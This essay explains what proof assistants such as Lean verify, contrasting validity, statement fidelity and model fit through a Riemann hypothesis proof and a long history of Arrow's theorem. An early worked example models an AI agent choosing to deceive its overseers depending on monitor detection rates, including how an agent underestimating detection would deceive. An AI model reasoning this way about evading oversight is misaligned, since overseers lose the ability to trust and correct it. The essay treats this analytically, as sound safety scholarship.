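# What machine-checked alignment theorems settle, and how disputes move to their assumptions

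## What a proof checker verifies and what it takes as given

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that do what their designers and users want. Since about 2016, some researchers have worked on it by proving theorems. They describe an AI system as a mathematical object, state assumptions about it and derive a conclusion, for instance that the system will let people switch it off. More recently, a few of them have had their proofs checked by a program called a proof assistant. People write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and the program checks every inference. Lean is the proof assistant that appears most often in recent work.

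Once a proof has been machine-checked, nobody can reasonably doubt that its conclusion follows from its assumptions. The check provides no evidence about whether those assumptions hold for any real AI system.

Every theorem is a conditional, meaning that if its premises hold, its conclusion does too. For example, the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has the rarely mentioned premise that the triangle lies on a flat surface. A triangle on a globe, with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, can have three right angles. The proof is still correct, but the theorem doesn't apply to globes, and rechecking the proof can't show whether a given surface is flat.

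### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, which fix what the terms mean, then a statement, then a proof of that statement. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain how Lean checks the proof in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes. Programming languages sort values into types, such as "whole number" or "list of length five", and check that each value has the type its context requires. Lean also treats a statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as a value of that type. Checking a proof is therefore the same sort of operation as checking that 7 is a whole number, but much longer.

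A component called the kernel does the checking, and in the standard version it is about 8,000 lines of code. It accepts or rejects the finished proof regardless of where the proof came from. A mathematician may have written it by hand, or a language model may have found it after a thousand failed attempts. Freer and Subramanian compare this to certificates in cryptography, where a small trusted checker examines the output of a search that nobody needs to trust.

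Lean's kernel accepts a few axioms without proof. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard ones. Roughly, they let a user treat logically equivalent statements as equal, merge objects that an equivalence relation links, and pick an element from any nonempty collection. A user can declare further axioms, and Lean accepts those without proof too, whatever their content. The placeholder "sorry" stands in for a missing proof so that the rest of the file still compiles. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of "sorry".

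An assumption about an AI system can enter a Lean result as an explicit "if" in the theorem's statement or as an axiom declared elsewhere in the file. The logical effect is much the same, but a person who reads only the statement will miss the axiom.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, and it bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the argument as about 17 million lines of Lean, more than any human can read. He said he was presenting the complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent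 Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop Lean and its main mathematical library, confirmed the proof in a day and reported the result in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of volunteers had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged the checks as they finished. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently in another language, accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes.

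The second kernel matters because Lean, like other software, has had bugs, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. The Lean and Mathlib communities add that a separate formal argument, which assumes set theory, shows that two of the other checkers cannot accept an invalid proof.

The software engineer Adam Langley points out in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that once the statement is correct, all that matters in principle is that a proof exists, whatever it contains. This is right if the aim is only to know that a conclusion follows. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and should give them insight. Alpöge's code falls short of that definition, but their objection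 is about what mathematicians want from proofs, and it gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

### Validity, fidelity and fit

Langley's condition, "once the statement is correct", leaves work for people to do. Anyone who meets a machine-checked theorem about the world can ask three things about it:

- Does the conclusion follow from the premises? This is internal validity, and the kernel settles it.
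- Does the formal statement say what its author meant? This is statement fidelity.
- Does the mathematical model match the real thing, the target system, in the respects the conclusion depends on? This is fit.

Statement fidelity is easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. The version requires $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This error is harmless in practice because nobody could prove the false statement. Errors are more worrying when they produce a true statement that isn't the intended one. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, give the example of an AI that tries to formalize "3/2 = 1.5" but forgets to specify the type of number.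 Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers and rounds the division down, which makes 3/2 = 1 a provable theorem.

Errors like this are common when AI systems do the translating. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of research-level mathematics on which the best agent produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the statements, but only 11.2% matched the intended meaning.

For the Riemann hypothesis, there was unusually good reason to trust the fidelity of the formal statement, which is one line long. It says that wherever the zeta function equals zero, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and excluding the point 1, where the function has no proper value, the real part of the input is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described its place in Mathlib more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have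 changed the statement to suit the argument. The volunteers also put the statement in a separate file, with "sorry" where the proof should be, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* remarks that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That is right about the proof, but confidence in the statement comes from experts having read that one line and the definitions it depends on.

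How much code a person must read to check what a theorem says varies widely. Yanahama and Sannai built a tool that removes code affecting only a theorem's proof and keeps code that can change the theorem's meaning. For one version of Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, the tool cut 1,963 pieces of code to 5. In a cryptography project full of custom definitions, it removed only 27% on average. Alignment theorems probably resemble the cryptography project, because Mathlib has no vetted definition of an overseer or a deceptive act, so whoever states the theorem has to write one.

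The Riemann hypothesis is about a mathematical object, the zeta function, so there is hardly any question of whether its formal definition fits something outside mathematics. The definition only has to agree with the one mathematicians use.

An alignment theorem might be about a decision process with a handful of states, but people care about it for what it might imply about a trained language model with millions of users. If the two differ in relevant ways, the theorem can be no guide to what the language model will do, even if it is valid and faithfully stated.

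Engineers sometimes get good evidence that a formal model fits the real system. Freer and Subramanian describe Cedar, Amazon's system for deciding who may access what. Its developers wrote a 1,700-line model of it in Lean and proved properties of the model. Customers use a separate program of 15,700 lines. To check whether the two agree, the developers run both on the same inputs, 100 million times a night, and compare the answers. Even for Cedar, then, the evidence of fit comes from testing. Cedar is also close to the best case, because the model and the software are both programs that take the same inputs and return "allow" or "deny". Nobody can make this comparison for a theorem about an agent's goals, because a language model's goals are not an output that can be read.

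### A worked example: when deception doesn't pay

Suppose an AI agent can deceive the people overseeing it. If it gets away with this it gains 1, if they catch it it loses 10, and if it behaves honestly it gets 0. Let $d$ be the probability of detection. The expected payoff from deception is

$$(1-d)\cdot 1 + d\cdot(-10) = 1 - 11d,$$

which is negative exactly when $d > 1/11$, or about 9.1%. Above that rate an agent that maximizes its expected payoff will prefer honesty. In Lean the main step looks like this:

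```lean
theorem deception_does_not_pay (d : ℝ) (h : 1 / 11 < d) :
    (1 - d) * 1 + d * (-10) < 0 := by
  linarith
```

The first line introduces a real number `d` and a premise, `h`, that `d` exceeds 1/11. The second line is the conclusion. `linarith` is an automatic procedure for linear inequalities that constructs a proof and passes it to the kernel.

Lean can certify this inequality beyond reasonable doubt. The proof does not establish whether $d$ is 0.5 or 0.01 for any actual monitoring system, or whether training produces an agent that weighs payoffs in this way, or at all. The words "deception" and "pay" appear only in the theorem's name, and the kernel would accept the same proof under a different name.

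The threshold also depends on the payoffs. It is $g/(g+L)$ for a gain of $g$ and a loss of $L$, so with a gain of 1 and a loss of only 1, the overseers would have to catch more than half of all deceptions.

A checked theorem can also mislead when its premises contradict each other. For example, we could add a second premise, that $d$ is less than 1/20. No number is both above 1/11 and below 1/20, so Lean will accept a proof of anything from these premises, including the claim that deception does pay. Such a theorem is vacuous, meaning that it is true only because nothing satisfies its premises. The contradiction is obvious in three lines, but it may not be in several hundred lines of definitions.

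### Four kinds of premise

Critics of alignment theorems often call the assumptions unverifiable. The word covers several different situations, and the detection example contains most of them.

Some premises can be measured now. Overseers could plant 100 deceptive acts in the work of a current model and count how many their monitor catches. If it catches 30, the estimate of $d$ is 0.30 with a standard error of roughly 0.05, well above 1/11. People can object to the test's design, for instance because planted deceptions may be cruder than the ones a model would choose for itself, but a better experiment can address such objections.

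Other premises can be measured only on present systems, though the conclusion is about future ones. A more capable model might deceive more skilfully. If each generation halved the detection rate, it would fall from 0.30 to 0.15 and then to 0.075, and the premise would be false after two generations even though the proof would still be valid. Today's measurements give some evidence about future rates, especially if they show a trend, but they support only a forecast. Calling these premises "unverifiable" is partly right, and for some it is right only until the future system exists and someone can test it. That may be too late to be useful if the theorem was the reason for building the system.

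Other assumptions are idealizations, which everyone involved knows to be false. No trained model computes expected payoffs exactly, so it would be pointless to try to verify that one does or to object merely that the assumption is false. The important question is whether the conclusion still holds when the idealization is relaxed, and mathematics can often answer it. Suppose the agent's estimate of its expected payoff can be too high by as much as $\varepsilon$. Deception still looks unattractive to the agent if $d > (1+\varepsilon)/11$. An error as large as 1 therefore raises the threshold to 2/11, or about 18%, and a monitor that catches 30% still suffices.

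The result still holds if the agent's arithmetic is somewhat imprecise, but it can fail if the agent underestimates the detection rate. An agent that believes the rate is 5% expects to gain 0.45 from deceiving, so it deceives, even though the true rate is 30%. A proof assistant is quite useful for exploring changes like these, because it shows which steps of the proof no longer work when a premise is altered.

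The last kind of premise is a normative condition, which states what an agent or a procedure ought to do. The inequality above contains none, but using it to argue that the agent is fit to deploy requires one, such as "it is acceptable to rely on an agent that stays honest only because dishonesty is too risky." Some people would accept this because societies routinely rely on penalties. Others would insist on an agent that doesn't want to deceive in the first place. Neither measuring $d$ nor improving the model of the agent would settle the disagreement. Normative conditions are the only kind of premise that is unverifiable in the strict sense, but people can still give reasons for and against them, as economists and philosophers have done since 1950 with the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.

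## Arrow's theorem since 1950: a settled proof and disputed conditions

Kenneth Arrow's theorem founded the modern theory of collective choice. It shows that no method of combining people's rankings of several options into one group ranking can meet all of a short list of mild-looking conditions. Economists have accepted the theorem since the early 1960s, but they still disagree about whether a good method should meet all the conditions. AI developers who train models on many people's judgements now face the same question.

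The difficulty is much older than Arrow. Suppose three voters rank three options, best first:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

If three voters rank options A, B and C, voters 1 and 3 may prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 B to C, and voters 2 and 3 C to A. Majority voting on each pair then puts A above B, B above C and C above A, so the group has no best option. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. He and his successors compared particular voting methods. Arrow instead wrote down requirements and asked which methods could meet them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains.

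### The theorem and its proof

A profile lists each person's ranking, which may include ties. The methods Arrow studied take a profile and return a social ranking. The conditions below follow the 1963 edition of his book, in the wording that is now standard.

- Unrestricted domain: the method gives a result for every possible profile. Three options have 13 possible rankings if ties count, so three voters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles.
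- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever everyone else prefers.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the social ranking of x against y is the same in both. Preferences about a third option make no difference.

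No method satisfies all five conditions when there are a finite number of people and at least three options. The political scientist William Riker concluded that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others concluded that at least one condition is unreasonable. Arrow himself called the conditions "value judgments" and thought them open to question.

The economist John Geanakoplos later found a proof about a page and a half long. It starts from a method that satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship and identifies the dictator in four steps.

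1. Take an option b and a profile in which every voter puts b either first or last. Then society must put b first or last too. Suppose it didn't, so that some option a was at least as high as b and some option c at least as low. Let every voter move c above a. Because b is at one end of every ballot, they can do this without changing how b compares with a or with c. By independence, a is still at least as high as b, and b as c, so a is at least as high as c. But everyone now prefers c to a, so by Pareto c is above a, which is a contradiction.
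2. Start with b last on every ballot, so that b is last socially. Let the voters move b to the top of their ballots one at a time. At the end b is first socially, and by step 1 it is never in the middle, so it must jump from last to first when one particular voter moves it. Call this person the pivotal voter.
3. The pivotal voter decides every pair that doesn't include b. Take any profile in which this voter prefers a to c, and change only the position of b. Everyone who moved before the pivotal voter puts b first, everyone who moved later puts it last, and the pivotal voter puts it between a and c. On a against b, the ballots now match those just before the jump, when b was last, so a is above b. On b against c, they match those just after the jump, so b is above c. Society therefore ranks a above c. Nobody's view of a against c has changed, so by independence society ranked a above c in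 the original profile as well, even if every other voter disagreed.
4. Now run the argument with c in place of b. Some voter is pivotal for c and decides every pair without c, including a against b. But in step 2 the voter who was pivotal for b changed the social ranking of a against b. Nobody else can be deciding that pair, so they are the same person, and this person is a dictator.

Steps 1 and 3 use independence to apply a conclusion about one profile to another, and most of the later dispute is about whether to accept independence as a condition.

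### False as first published

In his 1951 book, Arrow assumed at least one "free triple" rather than an unrestricted domain. A free triple is a set of three options that the voters may rank in any combination. In 1957 Julian Blau showed that the theorem is false under this condition. Eichinger (2009) sets out Blau's counterexample in *“A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare” (1950)*, a set of slides on Arrow's original paper.

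There are four options, a, b, c and d, and at least three voters, one of whom is called Glutton. Voters may rank a, b and c however they like, but Glutton must put d either first or last, and all the others must put it at the opposite end. The method copies Glutton's ranking of a, b and c, and puts d where the others put it.

This method always produces a ranking. It satisfies independence, because the ranking of a against b depends only on how Glutton ranks those two, and the ranking of d against a depends only on how the others rank those two. It respects unanimity, since nobody ever agrees with Glutton about d. Glutton isn't a dictator, because the others always overrule him on d, and nobody else is a dictator, because Glutton overrules them on a, b and c. The method also satisfies the two conditions that the 1951 list had in place of Pareto, which are that a rise on people's ballots never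 harms an option and that custom does not fix the ranking of any pair in advance.

Blau had exploited the difference between controlling three options and controlling all of them. One free triple is enough to prove that some voter decides everything within it. Extending that voter's control to d requires ballots that rank d among the other options, such as the ballot in step 3 that puts an option between two others. Blau's voters never cast such ballots.

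He repaired this by requiring every possible profile. He also proved that, under this wider requirement and Arrow's other conditions, unanimity is equivalent to the condition about custom. This is roughly how the Pareto condition entered the modern statement of the theorem. Later versions require less than an unrestricted domain. For example, it is enough that every three options form a free triple.

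In *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, Murakami (1961) accepted Blau's criticism but complained that the repaired theorem relied on much stronger assumptions and so seemed to lose much of its practical significance. He set out to show that the essence of Arrow's argument had survived almost unchanged. The counterexample supports him. Glutton decides the ranking of three of the four options, whatever anyone else thinks, so people who object to dictators would probably object to him too, even though he always loses on the fourth.

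Still, this was a failure of internal validity, because for six years the theorem in Arrow's book did not follow from its premises. A proof assistant, had one existed, would have rejected any attempt to prove it. The correction made the theorem true, but collective choice looked no easier afterward.

### What the machine checks found

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Routley wrote that both the original proofs of Arrow's theorem and the standard textbook proofs were invalid. Hardly anyone noticed, and some thirty years later Nipkow reported in *Social Choice Theory in HOL* that Google Scholar listed three citations of Routley's paper, compared with more than 5,000 for Arrow's book.

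Tobias Nipkow formalized Geanakoplos's pivotal-voter proof in the proof assistant Isabelle in the summer of 2002 but did not publish his formalization until 2009. By then, Wiedijk had published an independent formalization of the same proof in another proof assistant, Mizar, in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2007). The Isabelle version was about 350 lines long and the Mizar version about 1,000.

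Both men found the same small omission in step 1. If b is neither strictly first nor strictly last, some other option ranks at least as high as b and some other option ranks at least as low, but these may be the same option, a, if a ties with b. The repair introduces a further option and took Nipkow about 20 lines.

The third of Geanakoplos's three published proofs gave more trouble. It depends on a lemma that if every voter ranks A against B in one profile just as they rank A′ against B′ in another, society must rank the two pairs alike. The lemma is true, but its proof has to change when the pairs overlap. The 2001 version omits the cases in which an option is first in one pair and second in the other. Nipkow wrote to Geanakoplos about this in July 2002. The 2005 journal version covers a pair and its reversal, such as (A, B) and (B, A), but still omits pairs such as (A, B) and (B, C). In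 a 2007 textbook chapter, the computer scientist Noam Nisan tried to handle the overlaps by renaming the options. When Nipkow asked how this dealt with reversed pairs, Nisan replied that they could not arise, which would be right if the lemma were about one profile instead of two.

A widely used short proof of Arrow's theorem had a gap, which its author's revision only partly filled. A textbook author then made a different mistake in the same place. Other proofs had already established the theorem. Nipkow supplied the missing cases and confirmed Routley's observation that the number of options need not be finite.

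The formalizations also differ in what they prove. Write $a <_i b$ when voter $i$ strictly prefers b to a, and use a prime for a second profile. Wiedijk counts two profiles as agreeing about a and b when, for every voter,

$$a <_i b \leftrightarrow a <'_i b \quad\text{and}\quad b <_i a \leftrightarrow b <'_i a.$$

Nipkow's first formalization requires only the left-hand half, which makes a difference when ties are allowed. Suppose a is a reform and b is the status quo, and that everyone is indifferent between them in one profile and prefers the reform in the other. Nobody prefers the status quo in either profile, so the profiles agree on Nipkow's definition, and society must prefer the status quo in both or in neither. This rules out the sensible policy of reforming if people think it an improvement and otherwise keeping the status quo. Arrow's condition permits that policy. The Stanford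 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the more demanding condition as one people sometimes mistake for Arrow's.

Nipkow's first theorem is slightly weaker than Arrow's because it assumes more and so covers fewer methods. The April 2026 version of his files, *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow 2026), keeps the extra condition. This matters little, since Wiedijk proved the full theorem and Nipkow's second formalization removes the difference by excluding ties. But it clearly shows how validity differs from statement fidelity. Isabelle correctly accepts the proof, and only a reader who compares the definitions will notice that it isn't quite a proof of Arrow's theorem. The Isabelle files also declare "there are at least three options" as an axiom near the top, so this assumption doesn't appear in the final line, which states that a dictator exists.

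There is no sign that these formalizations changed any position in the debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry appeared seven years after Wiedijk's formalization and examines every condition at length, yet its bibliography lists neither his work nor Nipkow's. Nipkow himself thought it unclear whether more formalization would bring new insight into social choice. People who rejected one of the conditions had never doubted that the full list of conditions implies a dictator, so a better proof gave them no reason to reconsider.

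### Whether the theorem reaches welfare economics

An early dispute was about whether Arrow's result was relevant to the problem that interested welfare economists. Abram Bergson had introduced the social welfare function in 1938, and Paul Samuelson developed the idea. Their function ranked the possible states of a society, based on its members' actual preferences and a set of ethical judgements. Arrow used the same name for a rule that produces a ranking for any preferences the members might have.

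The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes changed we would have "a new world and a new order", with no reason for the new order to resemble the old one. He was in effect rejecting independence, which requires rankings in different possible worlds to match in certain respects. Samuelson likewise held that welfare economics needs only one preference profile, though it could be any one. Amartya Sen, and later Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Mongin, argued more exactly that Bergson and Samuelson could accept a rule covering every profile, as long as its results for different profiles didn't have to be related. Arrow's theorem then doesn't apply to them, because they never accepted one of its conditions.

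In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, tried to rule out this way around Arrow's theorem by proving impossibility theorems that don't require comparing two profiles. They replaced independence with a neutrality condition that applies within a single profile: if people's preferences over x and y follow the same pattern as their preferences over z and w, society must rank the two pairs the same way.

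Samuelson answered with an example about redistributing chocolate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar one. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and we could take a little from Peter and give it to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, Paul would still favour the transfer and Peter would still oppose it. The preferences are the same in both cases, so under neutrality taking from the rich to give to the poor is an improvement only if taking from the poor to give to the rich is too. Samuelson wrote of such a case that "one need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement."

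This reply seems right, given what Samuelson wanted from a welfare function. The 1976 theorems remain valid, but on this view nobody should want their neutrality condition. Someone who believes that only people's preferences matter, not who is rich or poor, would have to accept both the condition and the impossibility. After two rounds of theorems, the disagreement had shifted to whether facts other than preferences are relevant to justice.

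Even the case for non-dictatorship depends on the setting. The economist Aanund Hylland pointed out that in a single profile, a "dictator" is someone whose preferences coincide with the social ranking, and who may simply have been on the winning side. The encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, who has no opinions of his own and copies whoever sits next to him on a committee of three. He and his neighbour always form a majority, so whatever Zelig prefers wins. He therefore meets the formal definition of a dictator, although the committee votes democratically and he leads nobody. The definition works better with an unrestricted domain, because it must then hold in profiles where all the others disagree with the supposed dictator.

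### Oligarchs and porridge

The demand for a social ordering also had early critics, including James Buchanan, who argued in 1954 that Arrow had applied to groups a standard of rationality meant for individuals. In 1963 Arrow defended the demand differently, arguing that a group's final choice should not depend on the order in which it takes up the options. Charles Plott developed this idea in 1973. If the three voters in the earlier cycle choose within smaller sets before a final vote, whoever draws up the agenda can pick the winner. With the sets {A, B} and {B, C}, A and B reach the final and A wins. With {A, C} and {B, C}, C and B reach the final and B wins.

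Plott also noticed that avoiding this requires slightly less than a full ranking. Strict social preferences must be transitive (if x is above y and y above z, then x is above z), but ties need not be. Sen had shown that this weaker condition is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions, but Allan Gibbard then proved that every method satisfying them all is an oligarchy, in which some group gets its way whenever its members all strictly prefer the same thing, and each member can veto any strict social preference that goes against their own. Few people have accepted oligarchy as a way to avoid dictatorship. Gibbard's theorem doesn't settle whether transitivity is worth requiring, but it shows that relaxing it in this way gains little.

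Unrestricted domain is the condition with the most factual content. Suppose three bears are choosing a temperature for their shared porridge. Papa ranks the options hot, warm, cold; Mama ranks them cold, warm, hot; and Baby ranks them warm, hot, cold. Warm beats both hot and cold by two votes to one, and hot beats cold by the same margin, so there is no cycle. These preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options lie along a line and each bear likes them less the further they are from its favourite in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority voting always yields a ranking, with the median voter's favourite on top.

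Researchers can check whether a population's preferences are single-peaked. Christian List and colleagues (2013) examined deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue before answering, and found evidence that discussion sometimes moves people closer to single-peakedness. Such findings are useful to someone choosing a method for one familiar type of question, like the size of a budget, but less useful to someone writing a constitution, who cannot know what people will disagree about in fifty years. Arrow gave the same reason for the condition. If we don't want to assume anything about people's tastes in advance, the method has to work for all of them.

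### Sen and information about welfare

In Arrow's framework, a method uses only rankings. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so information about how strongly people feel would have been useless even if somebody could collect it. In 1970 Sen replaced the rankings with utility functions, which assign a number to each option for each person. This let him ask exactly how much information a method needs to avoid the impossibility.

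Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds when preferences are given as numerical utilities, if those utilities can't be compared between people. Suppose Ann's utilities are 10 for option A and 0 for option B, and Bob's are 0 for A and 6 for B. The totals favour A by 10 to 6. But if nothing connects Ann's scale to Bob's, we could equally well record Bob's utility for B as 12, and then the totals favour B. Because the choice of scale is arbitrary, a method has to give the same answer either way, so it can't use the totals. If the scales are comparable between people, the impossibility goes away, and a method can add up utilities, as classical utilitarians do, or follow John Rawls's rule of favouring the worst-off.

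Sen's result doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because it drops a restriction that Arrow built into the framework before listing any conditions. The dispute is then about whether comparisons between people are meaningful and whether anyone can make them reliably. Part of this is a hard measurement problem. We can test a claim to prefer x to y by offering the person that choice, but the economist Eric Maskin notes that no known experiment does the same for strength of preference. Choices between lotteries yield numbers, but these measure attitudes to risk rather than how much someone prefers an option. People would also have an incentive to exaggerate how strongly they feel, even with only two options.

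### The independence condition in numbers

Arrow's own arguments for independence were thin. He first imagined a candidate who dies after the polls close, and said that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how voters felt about the dead candidate. But in this example the set of candidates shrinks while preferences stay the same, whereas independence compares profiles in which preferences differ. In 1963 he added that nobody can observe preferences about options that aren't available. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objected that this stretches the word "irrelevant". In the 2000 American presidential election, independence forbids using voters' views of Abraham Lincoln to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, which seems fair. It also forbids using their views of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose support was as observable as anyone's. The Stanford Encyclopedia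 of Philosophy says that surprisingly little has been said over many decades to justify the condition.

The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, satisfies Arrow's other conditions and violates this one. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Suppose there are five voters, and two of them change their ballots:

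| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three voters | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Two voters | B, C, A | B, A, C |
| Points for A | 6 | 8 |
| Points for B | 7 | 7 |
| Points for C | 2 | 0 |
| Winner | B | A |

Three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A throughout, but the winner changes from B to A only because two voters changed their minds about C.

This looks like a defect, because C's position decides the election even though C is below B on every ballot in the table and so has no claim to win. If C had withdrawn before the switch, A would have beaten B by three votes to two. The rule also lets voters cheat. If the ballots after the switch are everyone's honest opinions, the two supporters of B can make B win by pretending to prefer C to A, which restores the ballots from before the switch. Borda is said to have replied indignantly to this kind of objection that his method was for honest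 people. The political scientist Iain McLean defends independence on these grounds, warning that without it there is "gross manipulability".

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Nipkow also checked in Isabelle, shows that any method for choosing a single winner is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation in some profile, provided at least three options can win. A critic who objects that Borda's method can be manipulated therefore has to argue that it is worse in this respect than its rivals. That depends on how often voters know enough about each other's ballots to profit from lying and how often they do lie, both of which researchers can study.

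Defenders of Borda see the change of winner as a sensible response to evidence. Before the switch, two voters rank another candidate between B and A, which suggests that they much prefer B. After the switch, they rank B and A next to each other, which suggests a milder preference. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) argues more generally that a method that uses only first choices, or only pairwise comparisons, discards much of the information on voters' ballots.

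Suppose each voter's utilities for the three candidates are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. On average the favourite gets 3/4, the middle candidate 1/2 and the last 1/4, so adjacent candidates on a ballot differ by 1/4 and the first and last differ by 1/2. Before the switch, if B is chosen over A, the two voters gain 1/2 each, or 1 in total, and the three voters lose 1/4 each, or 3/4 in total, so B is the better guess. After the switch the total gain is only 1/2 and the total loss is still 3/4, so A is the better guess. In both cases the Borda count picks the candidate with the higher expected total.

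Another argument against independence does not rely on intensity of preference. Fleurbaey imagines that Ann has ten apples and two oranges while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Whether this is fair might depend on whether either would rather have the other's basket. Suppose a society must decide whether to move one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann. Ann will favour the transfer and Bob will oppose it, whatever their tastes. But a society that cares about envy could reasonably allow the transfer under some tastes and refuse it under others, depending on whether either prefers the other's basket. Independence forbids this, because swapping baskets is not one of the two options being compared.

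### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, tries to keep only the desirable part of independence. He thinks the best justification for the condition is that it prevents spoilers, and gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Under plurality rule, which counts only first choices, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio splits Kasich's vote. If the 25% who rank Rubio first moved him to last, Kasich would win with 60%. Independence rules out this change of winner because no voter's preference between Kasich and Trump differs between the two cases.

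Maskin's modified condition requires the social ranking of x against y to stay the same across two profiles only when every voter ranks x and y the same way in both and has the same number of other candidates between them. This still excludes plurality rule, because no voter in the example ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump. But it permits the change of winner in the Borda table, where C moves out from between B and A.

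Maskin then proves that the Borda count is the only method that satisfies this condition together with unrestricted domain and five others. The method must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. Moving a candidate up must never hurt that candidate, and must break a tie in the candidate's favour. If several separate groups of voters each produce the same strict ranking, the candidate at the top must also come top when the groups vote together. The method must also be continuous, which roughly means that if one candidate is at least level with another in every profile of a sequence, the same is true in the profile that the sequence approaches.

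Part of the proof uses Condorcet's cycle. Let a third of the voters rank x, y, z, a third y, z, x, and a third z, x, y. Suppose the method puts x above y. If we rename x as y, y as z and z as x, we get the same three ballots, held by different thirds of the electorate. Since the method treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, it must also put y above z and z above x, which is a cycle. Putting y above x leads to a cycle in the same way, so x and y must tie. Two thirds of the voters rank x just above y, and one third rank y above x with z in between. One ballot with a gap of two places therefore offsets two ballots with a gap of one, as in the Borda count. None of Maskin's conditions refers to comparing the strength of different people's preferences, but together they require a particular way of doing so.

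In the talk *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, Maskin (2024) presents the same result as dissolving Arrow's problem. It does so for people who accept the weaker condition as a replacement. One reason to hesitate is Maskin's definition of "spoiler", which covers a candidate who changes the order of two others by moving from the bottom of some ballots to the top. In the Borda table, C moves between the bottom and the middle, so C doesn't count as a spoiler, even though B wins if C runs and A wins if C stays out.

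Another disputed step is the inference from candidates' positions in a voter's ranking to how strongly the voter prefers one to another. Maskin proves that a candidate ranked between two others indicates a larger expected gap in preference between them whenever the candidates are interchangeable to whoever is judging, and my uniform numbers are one such case. He argues that this condition holds if society chooses its voting method before it knows who will stand. But suppose B's party knows that the Borda count will be used and nominates C, a slightly worse copy of B. B's two supporters rank B, C, A, the other three voters rank A, B, C, and B wins an election that A would have won without C. C's position here is evidence of the party's tactics, but only weak evidence of how much anyone dislikes A.

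The uniqueness claim has its own crux. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs other methods for three candidates that satisfy the modified condition, treat voters and candidates alike, respect unanimity and respond properly when a candidate rises. Maskin reports one of Gendler's rules. Let $b_2$ and $b_1$ be the shares of voters who put x two places and one place above y, and let $b_{-2}$ and $b_{-1}$ be the shares who put y above x by the same distances. The rule puts x above y when

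$$(6 + b_2 + b_{-1})(2b_2 - b_{-1}) + (6 + b_1 + b_{-2})(b_1 - 2b_{-2}) > 0.$$

Gendler's rule is the Borda count, slightly modified by the two brackets that begin with 6. If 10% of voters put x two places above y, 35% put x one place above y, and 55% put y one place above x, the Borda count gives a tie, since 2 × 10 + 35 = 55. Gendler's rule gives −0.105, so y wins.

The condition about separate groups agreeing excludes this rule. Maskin defends that condition as very mild because nearly every method in use satisfies it. This is a fair point about existing methods, but it doesn't explain why a new method would be wrong to violate the condition. So the weaker independence condition doesn't single out the Borda count on its own, and someone who dislikes Borda can accept that condition and reject the one about groups.

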